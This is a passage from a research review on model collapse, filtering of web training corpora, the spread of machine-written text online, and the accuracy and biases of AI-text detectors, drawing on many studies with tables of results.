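Selection can also remove errors. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a model that labels examples and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share *φ* of the correctly labelled examples and a share *ψ* of the wrong ones. In the simplest version of their theory, with two possible labels and unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if:

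*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

Above that limit, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Staying below it means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without a verifier, *ψ* equals *φ* and the limit is 50% errors. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the generator keeps wrong and correct labels at the same rate, so the limit stays at 50%.

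Feng and colleagues tested this by training a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. After learning from 200,000 examples, the model got about 20% of new answers right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the model's own probabilities were a poor way to find it, since the candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

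A model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as many training examples. Accuracy nearly doubled when a verifier kept only the correct answers. Verifiers that let some wrong answers through also helped if they were accurate enough.

The second test, on summaries of news articles, is closer to the web. The generator was Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model fine-tuned on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. It then summarised all the articles, and the researchers compared four ways of choosing summaries for training:

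- Choosing the summaries with the most words in common with the professional ones worked best. Training on the top eighth beat training on all the professional summaries.
- Letting Llama 2 choose the summaries that it found most predictable also produced a better model than the generator.
- Choosing with Llama 3, a stronger model, worked about as well as choosing at random.
- Choosing at random gave a worse model than the generator at first and nearly matched it with more data.

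Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better at picking out the good ones among Llama 2's, which counts against the idea that any independent check is enough. Self-selection succeeded even though it is the clearest case of a filter that shares the generator's preferences. Feng and colleagues explain that it favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and that the generator hadn't trained on most of the articles. The articles therefore added new information even though the model judged its own work. Feng and colleagues measured word overlap with professional summaries after one round, so variety could have fallen while the score rose.

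Repeated rounds of generation and filtering can also improve models. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, had models generate data, filtered it with an external verifier, trained on what passed and repeated the process. This improved performance in image denoising and in mathematical reasoning, where the reward was based on whether the answer was right. Increasing the amount of data each round worked better than keeping it constant. Unlike mathematics problems, however, most web pages have no correct answer to check against.

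### A filter with only part of the picture

A verifier that compares text with a set of good examples needs those examples to cover everything worth keeping. Qiao and colleagues studied what happens when the examples leave something out. They were thinking of hospitals and banks, each of which can check generated data only against its own records.

In their theory, data accumulate as in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work, but a filter keeps only the generated samples closest to a fixed target. Accumulation then no longer prevents collapse. The average moves to the target, and the variance falls towards zero as a power of the number of generations, quickly at first and then slowly. This happens partly because the original data make up a shrinking share of the pool, falling to a tenth after nine rounds that each add as much data as the original set.

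The researchers first simulated ten-dimensional bell curves, with a filter that kept the 5% of samples closest to a target that differed from the true average. They then tried other shapes. The table gives the spread after 200 generations as a share of the starting spread, with 300 samples per generation.

| Starting data | Adding, no filter | Adding, filter | Replacing, no filter | Replacing, filter |
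|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with unequal spread | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Equal clusters | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Unequal clusters | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Many extreme values | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.23 | 0.00 |

The filter removed at least 86% of the spread even when old data stayed in the pool. Increasing the sample size to 500 didn't prevent this loss, although it would have reduced sampling error. In the data with unequal clusters, when old data stayed in the pool, the smallest cluster's weight after 200 generations was 0.21 without the filter and 0.17 with it. When new data replaced the old, the filter eliminated that cluster.

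The results for images are less uniform. In each round, a model generated 200,000 images, and a filter kept 50,000 and added them to the pool that supplied the next model's training set. Ten parties each held a skewed share of the real images, which the filters used as references but which never entered the pool. Each cell in the table gives two figures measured after ten rounds. The first is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The second is recall, here the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, so higher means more variety.

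| How images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 / 0.48 | 95 / 0.53 | 96 / 0.28 |
| Closest to the average of the reference images | 116 / 0.35 | 111 / 0.58 | 87 / 0.46 |
| Matching how features vary in the reference images | 115 / 0.47 | 131 / 0.55 | 92 / 0.51 |
| Spread across clusters of generated images | 102 / 0.40 | 89 / 0.53 | 87 / 0.48 |
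| Combined references from all ten parties | 71 / 0.58 | 65 / 0.71 | 69 / 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both filters that relied on a skewed reference had a worse FID than random choice. They did better on faces, perhaps because even a skewed sample of faces shows what most faces have in common. Recall was lower than with random choice only on CIFAR-10, so the loss of variety is less consistent than the loss of quality. The cluster method, which as described doesn't use the real images, had a better FID than random choice on all three datasets.

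The last row uses the better of two methods that combine the parties' references without sharing the images. It had the best FID and recall on every dataset. Ordinary filters also reduced collapse when each party held a representative sample instead of a skewed one, so the damage came from gaps in the reference.

In their one test with text, Qiao and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own news summaries, choosing the summaries with a verifier based only on technology articles. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen summaries, a gap that appeared early and persisted. This was a small test of topic coverage, but of these experiments it most closely resembles filtering with a quality classifier whose good examples come from only a few kinds of writing.

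The training pools in these experiments received no fresh real data, whereas most of a general web crawl is human-written. The quality filter also scores that human text against the same partial reference, so the reference can narrow a corpus in a single pass, without any loop.

### Machine-written text in large-scale pretraining

Most of the experiments so far used images, simulations or fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters each and on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl pages with text that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had written. Some of that text rephrased crawled pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The rest consisted of new textbook chapters on subjects taken from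 the crawl.

They measured loss, the error in predicting held-out text, on a range of English sources. The results depended on the kind of text:

- A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds crawled text reached the same loss as crawled text alone with 5 to 10 times less training, when there was plenty of data.
- Rephrased text alone was no better than crawled text.
- Textbook text alone was clearly worse than crawled text.
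- A mixture with one-third textbook text overtook crawled text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds textbook text stayed behind.

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was near 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small training runs and higher in larger ones. Text from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was no more useful than text from one with 8 billion, and the larger model's Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse.

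These results contradict the claim that any machine-written text in a corpus makes a model worse. They also fit the distinction between text that carries over information from human pages and text that a model makes up from a keyword. The machine-written quarter of the web probably includes both, in unknown proportions, so the 30% figure isn't a safe limit for a crawl. Part of the benefit may come from rewriting removing clutter, since the comparison was with unfiltered pages.

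Kang and colleagues studied only one generation and did not train further models on the new models' output, so they couldn't observe a loop. They found that the machine-written text used a slightly narrower range of words than the crawl, even where training on it improved the loss. Average loss can improve while a model gets worse at rare kinds of text, which is the decline that the narrowing argument predicts.

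### What makes selection help or narrow

Selection helped most when the filter could detect the generator's mistakes. The verifiers in the matrix task had the right answers, and the best summary filter had professional summaries for comparison. Selection did harm when the filter favoured a narrow range of outputs, as with the aeroplane classifier and the technology verifier. Selection can't correct a mistake that the generator and the filter share. If a language model tends to write confident medical advice in an encyclopedic tone, and a quality classifier has learned to reward that tone, the false sentence about insulin in the fasting article passes the filter because it is written in that tone.

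An independent filter can still be inaccurate, as the Llama 3 result shows. Its usefulness depends on how often it keeps good and bad examples from the particular generator (*φ* and *ψ* in Feng and colleagues' formula). A developer has to measure both rates on that generator's output, because a filter's general ability doesn't predict them.

Even a checker that makes no mistakes can reduce variety. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the checker keeps all the correct solutions and nothing else, 90% of what it keeps will be solutions to easy problems. A model trained on these solutions would see few hard problems, and if it then wrote its own problems in the same proportions, the next round would have even fewer. The developer can prevent this by choosing how many problems of each kind to include.

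The filter's criterion also matters when the aim is to preserve variety. *No Model Required* (2026) compared two filters for models fine-tuned repeatedly on generated text. A filter based on the probabilities that the model in training assigned to the text did not significantly improve any measure of diversity. A filter that estimated unpredictability from the text alone clearly improved vocabulary size, repetition and the variety of three-word phrases. The paper also cites earlier work in which selecting for acceptable grammar made collapse worse. Web filters may carry the same risk, since they can easily reward fluent sentences and mistake unusual ones for errors.

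Quality classifiers for web pages can't check text against known correct answers, so they are closer to the filters that caused narrowing. But they work on mostly human text, which the collapse experiments lacked, so the toy case with filtered human text is probably the nearest comparison. In that case, removing every machine-written page would raise the variance only from 0.48 to 0.55, while keeping those pages and no longer filtering the human text would raise it to 0.88.

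## Is web text and training data becoming less varied?

In the toy case, filtering human-written text reduced variety more than the loop did. Checking this on real text is difficult because "narrowing" can mean three things, each with its own measure:

- Web text is narrowing if randomly chosen pages become more alike over time. Researchers often measure this with embeddings, taking the average cosine similarity between pairs of pages. Two articles about fasting would score fairly close to 1, and an article about fasting and one about drain repair close to 0.
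- A filter narrows a corpus if the pages it keeps are spread less evenly over topics than the pages it received. Entropy measures the spread: *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of the corpus. A corpus with entropy *H* is as varied as one with 2^*H* equally common topics.
- Model output is narrow if a model's answers to an open-ended request resemble one another more than people's answers do.

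### New pages in the Internet Archive

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on web text in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples of web addresses from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, and downloaded the oldest saved copy of each page. They balanced the samples by date, file type, top-level domain and the page's depth within its site to keep heavily archived sites from dominating. They kept only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words, which would exclude many shop pages. They counted a page as new when the archive first saved it, so some pages may be older than their recorded dates.

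They compared four AI-text detectors on text length, web formatting, language, and the family and version of the model that wrote the text. They chose Pangram v3, a commercial detector that made no errors on texts longer than 50 words. But each length group had only 20 machine-written and 20 human-written texts, and a detector with a 14% error rate would get all 20 texts of one kind right about 5% of the time. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new sites as machine-written or machine-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

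Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common beliefs about machine-written text. They surveyed 853 US adults about the beliefs and, for each belief, checked whether a matching measure rose or fell with the machine-written share of each monthly sample. In the table, *p* is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the measure and the machine-written share were unrelated.

| Belief | Adults who agreed | Measure | Correlation | *p* |
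|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unique ideas and viewpoints | 61% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More false information | 75% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| More artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer text with less content | 61% | How well the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
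| One generic writing style | 83% | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for meaning and sentiment are statistically significant, and both also pass the stricter threshold of 0.008 that corrects for running six tests. The machine-written share accounts for about 22% of the monthly variation in similarity and 31% of the variation in sentiment (the squares of the correlations).

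Machine-written pages had an average similarity of 0.0701 with one another, compared with 0.0526 for human-written pages. That is 33% higher, but both figures are close to zero, so two random pages usually have little in common whoever wrote them. The effect on the web as a whole is smaller still. If a share *m* of pages is machine-written, the average similarity of all pairs is:

*m*² × 0.0701 + (1 − *m*)² × 0.0526 + 2*m*(1 − *m*) × *c*

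Here *c* is the average similarity between a machine-written page and a human-written one, which the paper doesn't report. In a large sample, *c* can't exceed √(0.0701 × 0.0526), or about 0.061. With *m* at 35%, the overall average would be at most 0.058, which is 11% higher than the average for human-written pages alone. If *c* were below 0.048, adding the machine-written pages would make the sample more varied, because they would cover subjects that the human-written pages don't.

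The difference in sentiment is larger, with an average positive score of 0.70 for machine-written pages and 0.34 for the others. But machine-written text is most common on commercial sites, and advertisements tend to be cheerful whoever writes them. Comparing pages from the same kind of site would show how much of the difference comes from authorship.

### Why the correlations do not show cause

The machine-written share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with it, including changes in what the Internet Archive saves or in the kinds of site people build. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, which makes the *p*-values smaller than they should be. A better test would be whether similarity jumps in the months when the machine-written share jumps. Another would be whether human-written pages became more alike over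 the same period, since machine-written pages can't directly cause that.

Text can become more similar for reasons other than chatbots. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, measured how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another and found that similarity rose steadily, starting years before ChatGPT. They suggest that older translation software caused the rise, but didn't test this. The number of articles also varied from year to year, so the trend itself is doubtful. Still, a study whose data starts in 2022 would miss any earlier rise and could wrongly attribute a continuing trend to chatbots.

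The non-significant results are weak evidence too. For style, the data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the 0.47 found for meaning. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style, because they depend heavily on a page's subject. For factual accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five pages, so the sample was at most 250 pages, or about eight a month. A moderate rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

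### How much filters narrow a corpus

Quality filters can change the mix of topics in a corpus even if language models write no web pages. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 50 million documents from each of several corpora, including their own. A small classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels sorted the documents into 26 broad topics and 105 narrow ones. The table converts their entropy figures into the equivalent number of equally common topics.

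| Corpus | Entropy, broad topics | Equivalent number | Entropy, narrow topics | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 | 5.917 | 60 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 | 6.148 | 71 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 | 6.122 | 70 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 | 6.075 | 67 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.086 | 17.0 | 6.034 | 66 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 | 5.477 | 45 |

FineWeb-Edu is the least varied by both measures. Its three largest topics make up 48% of its documents, and it has 32% fewer distinct words and phrases than DCLM in a sample of similar length. This is partly by design, since its classifier selects educational pages.

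The other four corpora are slightly less varied than Common Crawl across broad topics but more varied across narrow ones. A filter can have this effect by removing many pages from the largest narrow topics, which leaves the remaining pages more evenly spread across topics. Filtering therefore doesn't always narrow a corpus by topic, and the result depends on what the filter selects for. In CuraWeb's pipeline, entropy for broad topics hardly changed during rule-based filtering, quality filtering and deduplication. It then fell from 4.417 to 4.295 in the last two steps, which selected documents for their knowledge and usefulness.

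Less variety may also make a corpus less useful. When Li and colleagues trained identical models on 200 billion tokens from each filtered corpus, the FineWeb-Edu model had the lowest average benchmark score, 44.3%. But variety isn't enough by itself, since Nemotron-CC, the most varied of these corpora by topic, came third of five. CuraWeb came first with 48.1%, though its developers designed the comparison.

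### Whose writing filters remove

Topic entropy can't show whether a filter removes some people's writing more than others'. Earlier audits, mostly of text written before ChatGPT, found that quality filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues also found large differences between occupations. Newer audits cover dialect and the people mentioned on pages.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "He be driving" describes a habit. In most of the corpora they examined, a dialect classifier labeled about 0.1% of documents or fewer as African American Language. The share was 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

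C4 exists both with and without its banned-word list, so the effect of this harm filter is easy to isolate. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. Some of the removed text was offensive material that the list's designers meant to exclude.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to mainstream English, which makes removal more likely. This fits older findings on toxicity filters, but the classifier used to identify the dialect is unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample of its labels in C4 and found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident and only 23% where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists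 of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used texts with high-confidence labels, so some of the low scores may be due to such lists rather than dialect. Transcripts of real conversations don't have this problem, and 11 of the 16 filters scored them above tweets and song lyrics, but that test had no matching transcripts in mainstream English.

Stranisci and Hardmeier instead counted mentions of named people in English pages from the August 2024 crawl and looked up each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonised countries and from some ethnic minorities in Western countries. The figures are the shares of mentions that each filter removed.

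| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: C4's banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Harm: classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harm: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality: resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

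The word list and the Jigsaw classifier removed a larger share of women's mentions than men's. Part of the reason is pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The quality filters removed more mentions of men, and far more text overall than the harm filters did. The Reddit-based filter would raise women's share of all mentions from 21% to 25%. Mentions don't show who wrote the pages, because a page by a woman may mention only men.

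Quality filters are also poor substitutes for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences, but about 90% of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged.

These audits show that filters can change whose writing and whose names a corpus contains before machine-written text has any effect. None of them separates machine-written pages from human-written ones.

### How varied model output is

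*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models often repeat themselves on open-ended requests, and that different models give very similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. Its own sample of 750 such metaphors from 15 models didn't show the tight two-cluster structure. It also argues that the original study compared models against too weak a baseline.

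*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models in 13 languages with people's answers. The average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models, and about 0.66 between people's answers. The models' answers were significantly less varied than people's in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. So having many models on the market restores only some of the variety that a single model lacks.

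This narrowness doesn't necessarily carry over to what people publish. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. After language models arrived, vocabulary became 19% more varied on a measure of how long a text runs before its words start to repeat. Variation in sentence length hardly changed. But the papers shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those from the previous decade. The rise remained after the researchers excluded vocabulary about artificial intelligence, so it isn't explained by the growing number of papers on that subject. The researchers suggest that authors use language models unevenly and edit the results. A research paper probably gets more editing than a page on an advertising site, so the web may have changed more.

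### Following filtered corpora over time

To separate the effects of the crawl, the filter and machine-written text, researchers would need to apply one fixed filter to crawls from different years, apply several filters to the same crawl, and repeat both comparisons with machine-written pages removed. No study covered here does all three.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It tracks FineWeb-Edu from 2013 to 2025, Nemotron-CC to 2024 and DCLM to 2022. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress, and their topics and grammar moved steadily away from those of 2013. The estimated likelihood of machine writing in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. Most of the other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can't have started them, though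 it may have sped them up.

The content of these corpora has shifted more than it has narrowed. Thomas and colleagues used embeddings to represent each document as a point, and found that the centre of each year's points drifted away from its 2013 position. In a narrowing corpus, the points would move closer together. The average distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than 10% of the distance the centre moved. That comparison could still hide some crowding, because it doesn't measure the change relative to the original spacing.

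Part of the drift comes from changes in the crawl. In 2017, Common Crawl began including more sites linked from popular ones, and the number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two corpora. More recently, site owners have begun blocking crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of those rated low. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking could therefore narrow the range of news in a corpus even if the filters stayed the same.

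Thomas and colleagues argue that filtering did not cause the drift, because average quality scores hardly changed from year to year in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. This is weak evidence because both corpora contain only pages that had already passed the filter. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored FineWeb text that had not yet gone through the educational filter and found that the share passing its threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

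A filter that favours machine-written pages would explain some of this rise, but probably not all of it. The Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment suggested that the filter might pass machine-written pages roughly 1.75 times as often as human-written ones. At that ratio, if 11% of pages were machine-written, as in January 2025, the pass rate would reach only about 9.0%.

Researchers could make one of the missing comparisons with existing methods. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes corpora in seven South Slavic languages, built with practically the same pipeline from two crawls two to three years apart. The later crawl yielded 57% more words. Because the pipeline barely changed, researchers could also compare how varied the two versions are, then repeat the comparison without the pages that a detector flags.

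The loop's third premise, that models trained on a filtered slice of the web write less varied text, has the least support from real corpora. Models write less varied answers than people, but their later chatbot training could be the cause. An earlier experiment showed that a classifier can tell which filtered corpus a model learned from, but a recognisable style can still be varied. Researchers could test the premise by training identical models on filtered and unfiltered text from the same crawl and comparing how varied their writing is. The fifth premise also lacks a field test, because no one has measured whether new human-written pages make up for any lost variety.

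## What developers can do, and what each remedy costs

The most direct remedy is to remove every page that an AI-text detector flags as machine-written. Suppose that 240,000 of 1,000,000 crawled pages are machine-written, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. Removing the flagged pages lowers the machine-written share from 24% to 3.1%, but the developer also loses 7,600 human-written pages, leaving 752,400 of them alongside 24,000 machine-written ones.

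Measured error rates are often worse. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) trained one type of detector on two collections and tested both versions on local news. The version trained mostly on questions and answers caught nearly all the machine-written articles but also flagged 43% of the human-written ones. The version trained on more varied text flagged only one of 1,199 human-written articles but caught only 48% of the machine-written ones. The table applies these rates to the same million pages, along with the rates Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text.

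| Detector | Machine-written pages caught | Human-written pages flagged | Human-written pages lost | Machine-written share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 1% | 7,600 | 3.1% |
| Open Pangram, English | 72% | 4.5% | 34,200 | 8.5% |
| News test, varied training text | 48% | 0.08% | about 600 | 14.1% |
| News test, questions and answers | nearly 100% | 43% | about 330,000 | near 0% |

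Detectors also take time or money to run at scale. Visokay and colleagues scored about 30 texts a second with Open Pangram. At that speed, one copy would need about ten years to score the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication in Olmo 3, and a thousand copies would need about four days. The commercial Pangram 4 detected 71% of the machine-written text in a non-English benchmark, compared with 36% for the open version. But it is priced by the word, so the researchers ran it on only a small sample of their crawled pages.

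### Training less often on suspect pages

A developer can also keep suspect pages but train on them less often. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, gave each text *i* this weight:

weight(*i*) = (1 − *q*(*i*))^*b* / sum of (1 − *q*)^*b* over all texts

Here *q* is the detector's estimate that the text is machine-written, and *b* sets how strongly that estimate counts. With *b* = 1, a text with *q* = 0.2 is eight times as likely to enter the training set as one with *q* = 0.9. The detector correctly classified 95% of test texts similar to its training data, and 86% when the topics and the model that wrote the text were new.

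They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia passages. Each model then wrote new endings for the passages, and the next generation trained on a mixture of human and machine-written text. Training on all of this text made the models steadily worse over ten generations, while weighted sampling prevented the decline. The final model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.5% to 7.4% lower with weighting than without it in 11 of 12 set-ups, and 26% lower in the twelfth.

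When the mixture was half human-written text, weighted sampling even worked better than training on the human text alone. Part of that gain may come from extra training, because the weighted sample was three times as large as the human half. Drayson and colleagues used models with at most 360 million parameters and did not train any from scratch, so the size of the benefit for a web corpus is unknown.

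Developers also don't know how much machine-written text they need to remove. Ott cites a theoretical result in which a model can stop improving as its training data grows, even if as little as 0.1% of that data is machine-written. Even the illustrative detector would leave 30 times that much. But rephrased text made training more efficient in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so removing all machine-written text could discard useful pages. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough share of real data, which doesn't require removing every machine-written page.

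Developers can also change the training itself, which requires no detector. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), the model is trained to ignore words it already predicts with high confidence, which are more common in machine-written text. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much machine-written data before they began to collapse. The model also learns less from human text, because that contains predictable words too.

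### Whose pages a detector removes

An average false positive rate of 1% can hide a heavy loss for one group. If a group wrote 5% of the human pages in the example, or 38,000, and a detector flagged 20% of them, the group would lose 7,600 pages. The average would be 1% if the detector flagged no other human pages.

Error rates on non-native English vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using each detector's standard settings. Of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT 25%, RADAR 88% and one simple statistical method all of them. A detector that flags everything probably has an unsuitable threshold. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors flag non-native writers more often.

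It compared each of 135,389 manuscripts with a version that a professional editor had corrected. Among the older manuscripts, editing lowered the share flagged by one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, and raised the share flagged by another, LastDE+, from 20% to 27%. The author and content stayed the same, so the detectors were responding to style.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) directly compared groups of writers. The detector that performed best on school essays seems to have flagged as machine-written 23% of essays by students still learning English and 15% of those by other students. These figures are correct only if "recall" in the paper means the share of human essays that the detector classified as human, which the paper's discussion implies but doesn't state.

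The measured gap for autistic writers is small. Chambers and Kelley (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjusting for other features of the text, the researchers found that posts from the autism forums had 25% higher odds of being flagged, or 50% higher when they cut all posts to 300 words. They inferred who was autistic from the forum. The detector dates from 2019, so the gap for current detectors could be larger or smaller.

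Detectors trained on English can be unreliable in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that such detectors wrongly flagged human writing in Kazakh and also missed machine-written text. It traces some of these errors to thresholds that had not been calibrated on Kazakh writing. Developers can fix those errors by calibrating thresholds for each language, but they need a sample of reliably human text in every one.

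Light editing by a language model raises detectors' error rates by much more than any of the gaps between groups. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees. Most of their 12 detectors flagged 1% to 8% of the originals. After Llama 2 made "extremely minor" changes, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports similar results for research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After light edits, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

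Some developers may want to remove text edited by a model, but its content still comes from a person. The 24% estimate for the web includes edited pages, so a filter that removed every page in that estimate would lose an unknown amount of human material. Some detectors have a separate "mixed" label, and keeping pages with that label would reduce the loss. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. Counting "mixed" as well raised the false positive rate, especially for Pangram.

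### The argument that detectors measure typicality

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that many of these errors have one cause. Detectors partly measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and careful formal prose is predictable whoever writes it. One of the detectors tested gave the median formal essay by a native speaker a 99.5% chance of being machine-written, but gave only about 10% to text from a model set to choose less likely words.

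To test this, Smirnov compared human and machine-written texts that were equally typical. On text from unfamiliar models, the detector's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to chance. On news like its training data, the AUC stayed at 0.99. So the detector had learned signs of machine writing besides typicality, but they didn't carry over to new models.

This is a serious problem for web filters, because new models appear constantly. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar models, the detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Non-native English was easier to protect, and two of the three types of detector wrongly flagged 13% of it or less. Smirnov tried six kinds of technical fix, and none removed the bias without weakening detection. Only training on labelled formal human writing worked, and each new population would need its own labelled examples.

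The argument doesn't apply to every detector. Binoculars compares a text's predictability with a baseline, and it did not rank formal writing as more machine-like than informal writing. But at a 1% false positive rate, it detected only 16% of text from unfamiliar models, compared with 97% for a trained detector that Smirnov had adjusted. Pangram 4 flagged almost no web pages from before 2022. Park and colleagues' results are also evidence against a single cause, because the same editing moved different detectors' scores in opposite directions.

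Where the bias exists, running a quality classifier that favours formal prose before the detector makes the detector's false positive rate higher than it would be on the raw crawl. Developers should therefore measure the detector's false positive rate on pages that have passed the quality filter.

### Testing a batch of text for contamination

A developer who buys or downloads a large batch of text may only need to know whether it contains an unusual amount of machine-written material. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test that scores a whole batch. It measures the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. The score is the batch's distance from a reference sample of older human text:

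*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

*f* contains the batch's three measurements, *μ* contains their averages in the reference sample, and Σ describes how they vary together in that sample. Dividing by this variation prevents a measurement that naturally fluctuates a lot from dominating the score.

Legal and medical documents are repetitive even when people write them, so each subject needs its own reference sample. When Myakala and colleagues used the reference sample itself to set a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the test wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, medical and encyclopedic batches. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of clean text lowered the rate to 4%.

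The evidence that the test finds contamination is weak. The score closely tracked the amount of contamination (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the contamination consisted of repetitive templates the researchers had written by hand. A measure based on vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. The researchers have not yet compared the test with simply averaging an existing detector's scores over a batch.

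Their small trial of removing suspect text also shows that filtering can delete useful material. They trained a model on eight invented facts in a mixture that was 70% contamination. The model learned the facts well without filtering, so there was no damage to repair. Removing the highest-scoring 75% of the text deleted some of the facts, and recall fell.

### Retraining and testing harm classifiers

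Removing machine-written pages does nothing about harmful pages that the detector misses. A developer can also retrain the harm classifier on labelled machine-written examples. The fake-news experiments suggest that these examples need to include both harmless and harmful text, so that authorship doesn't predict the label.

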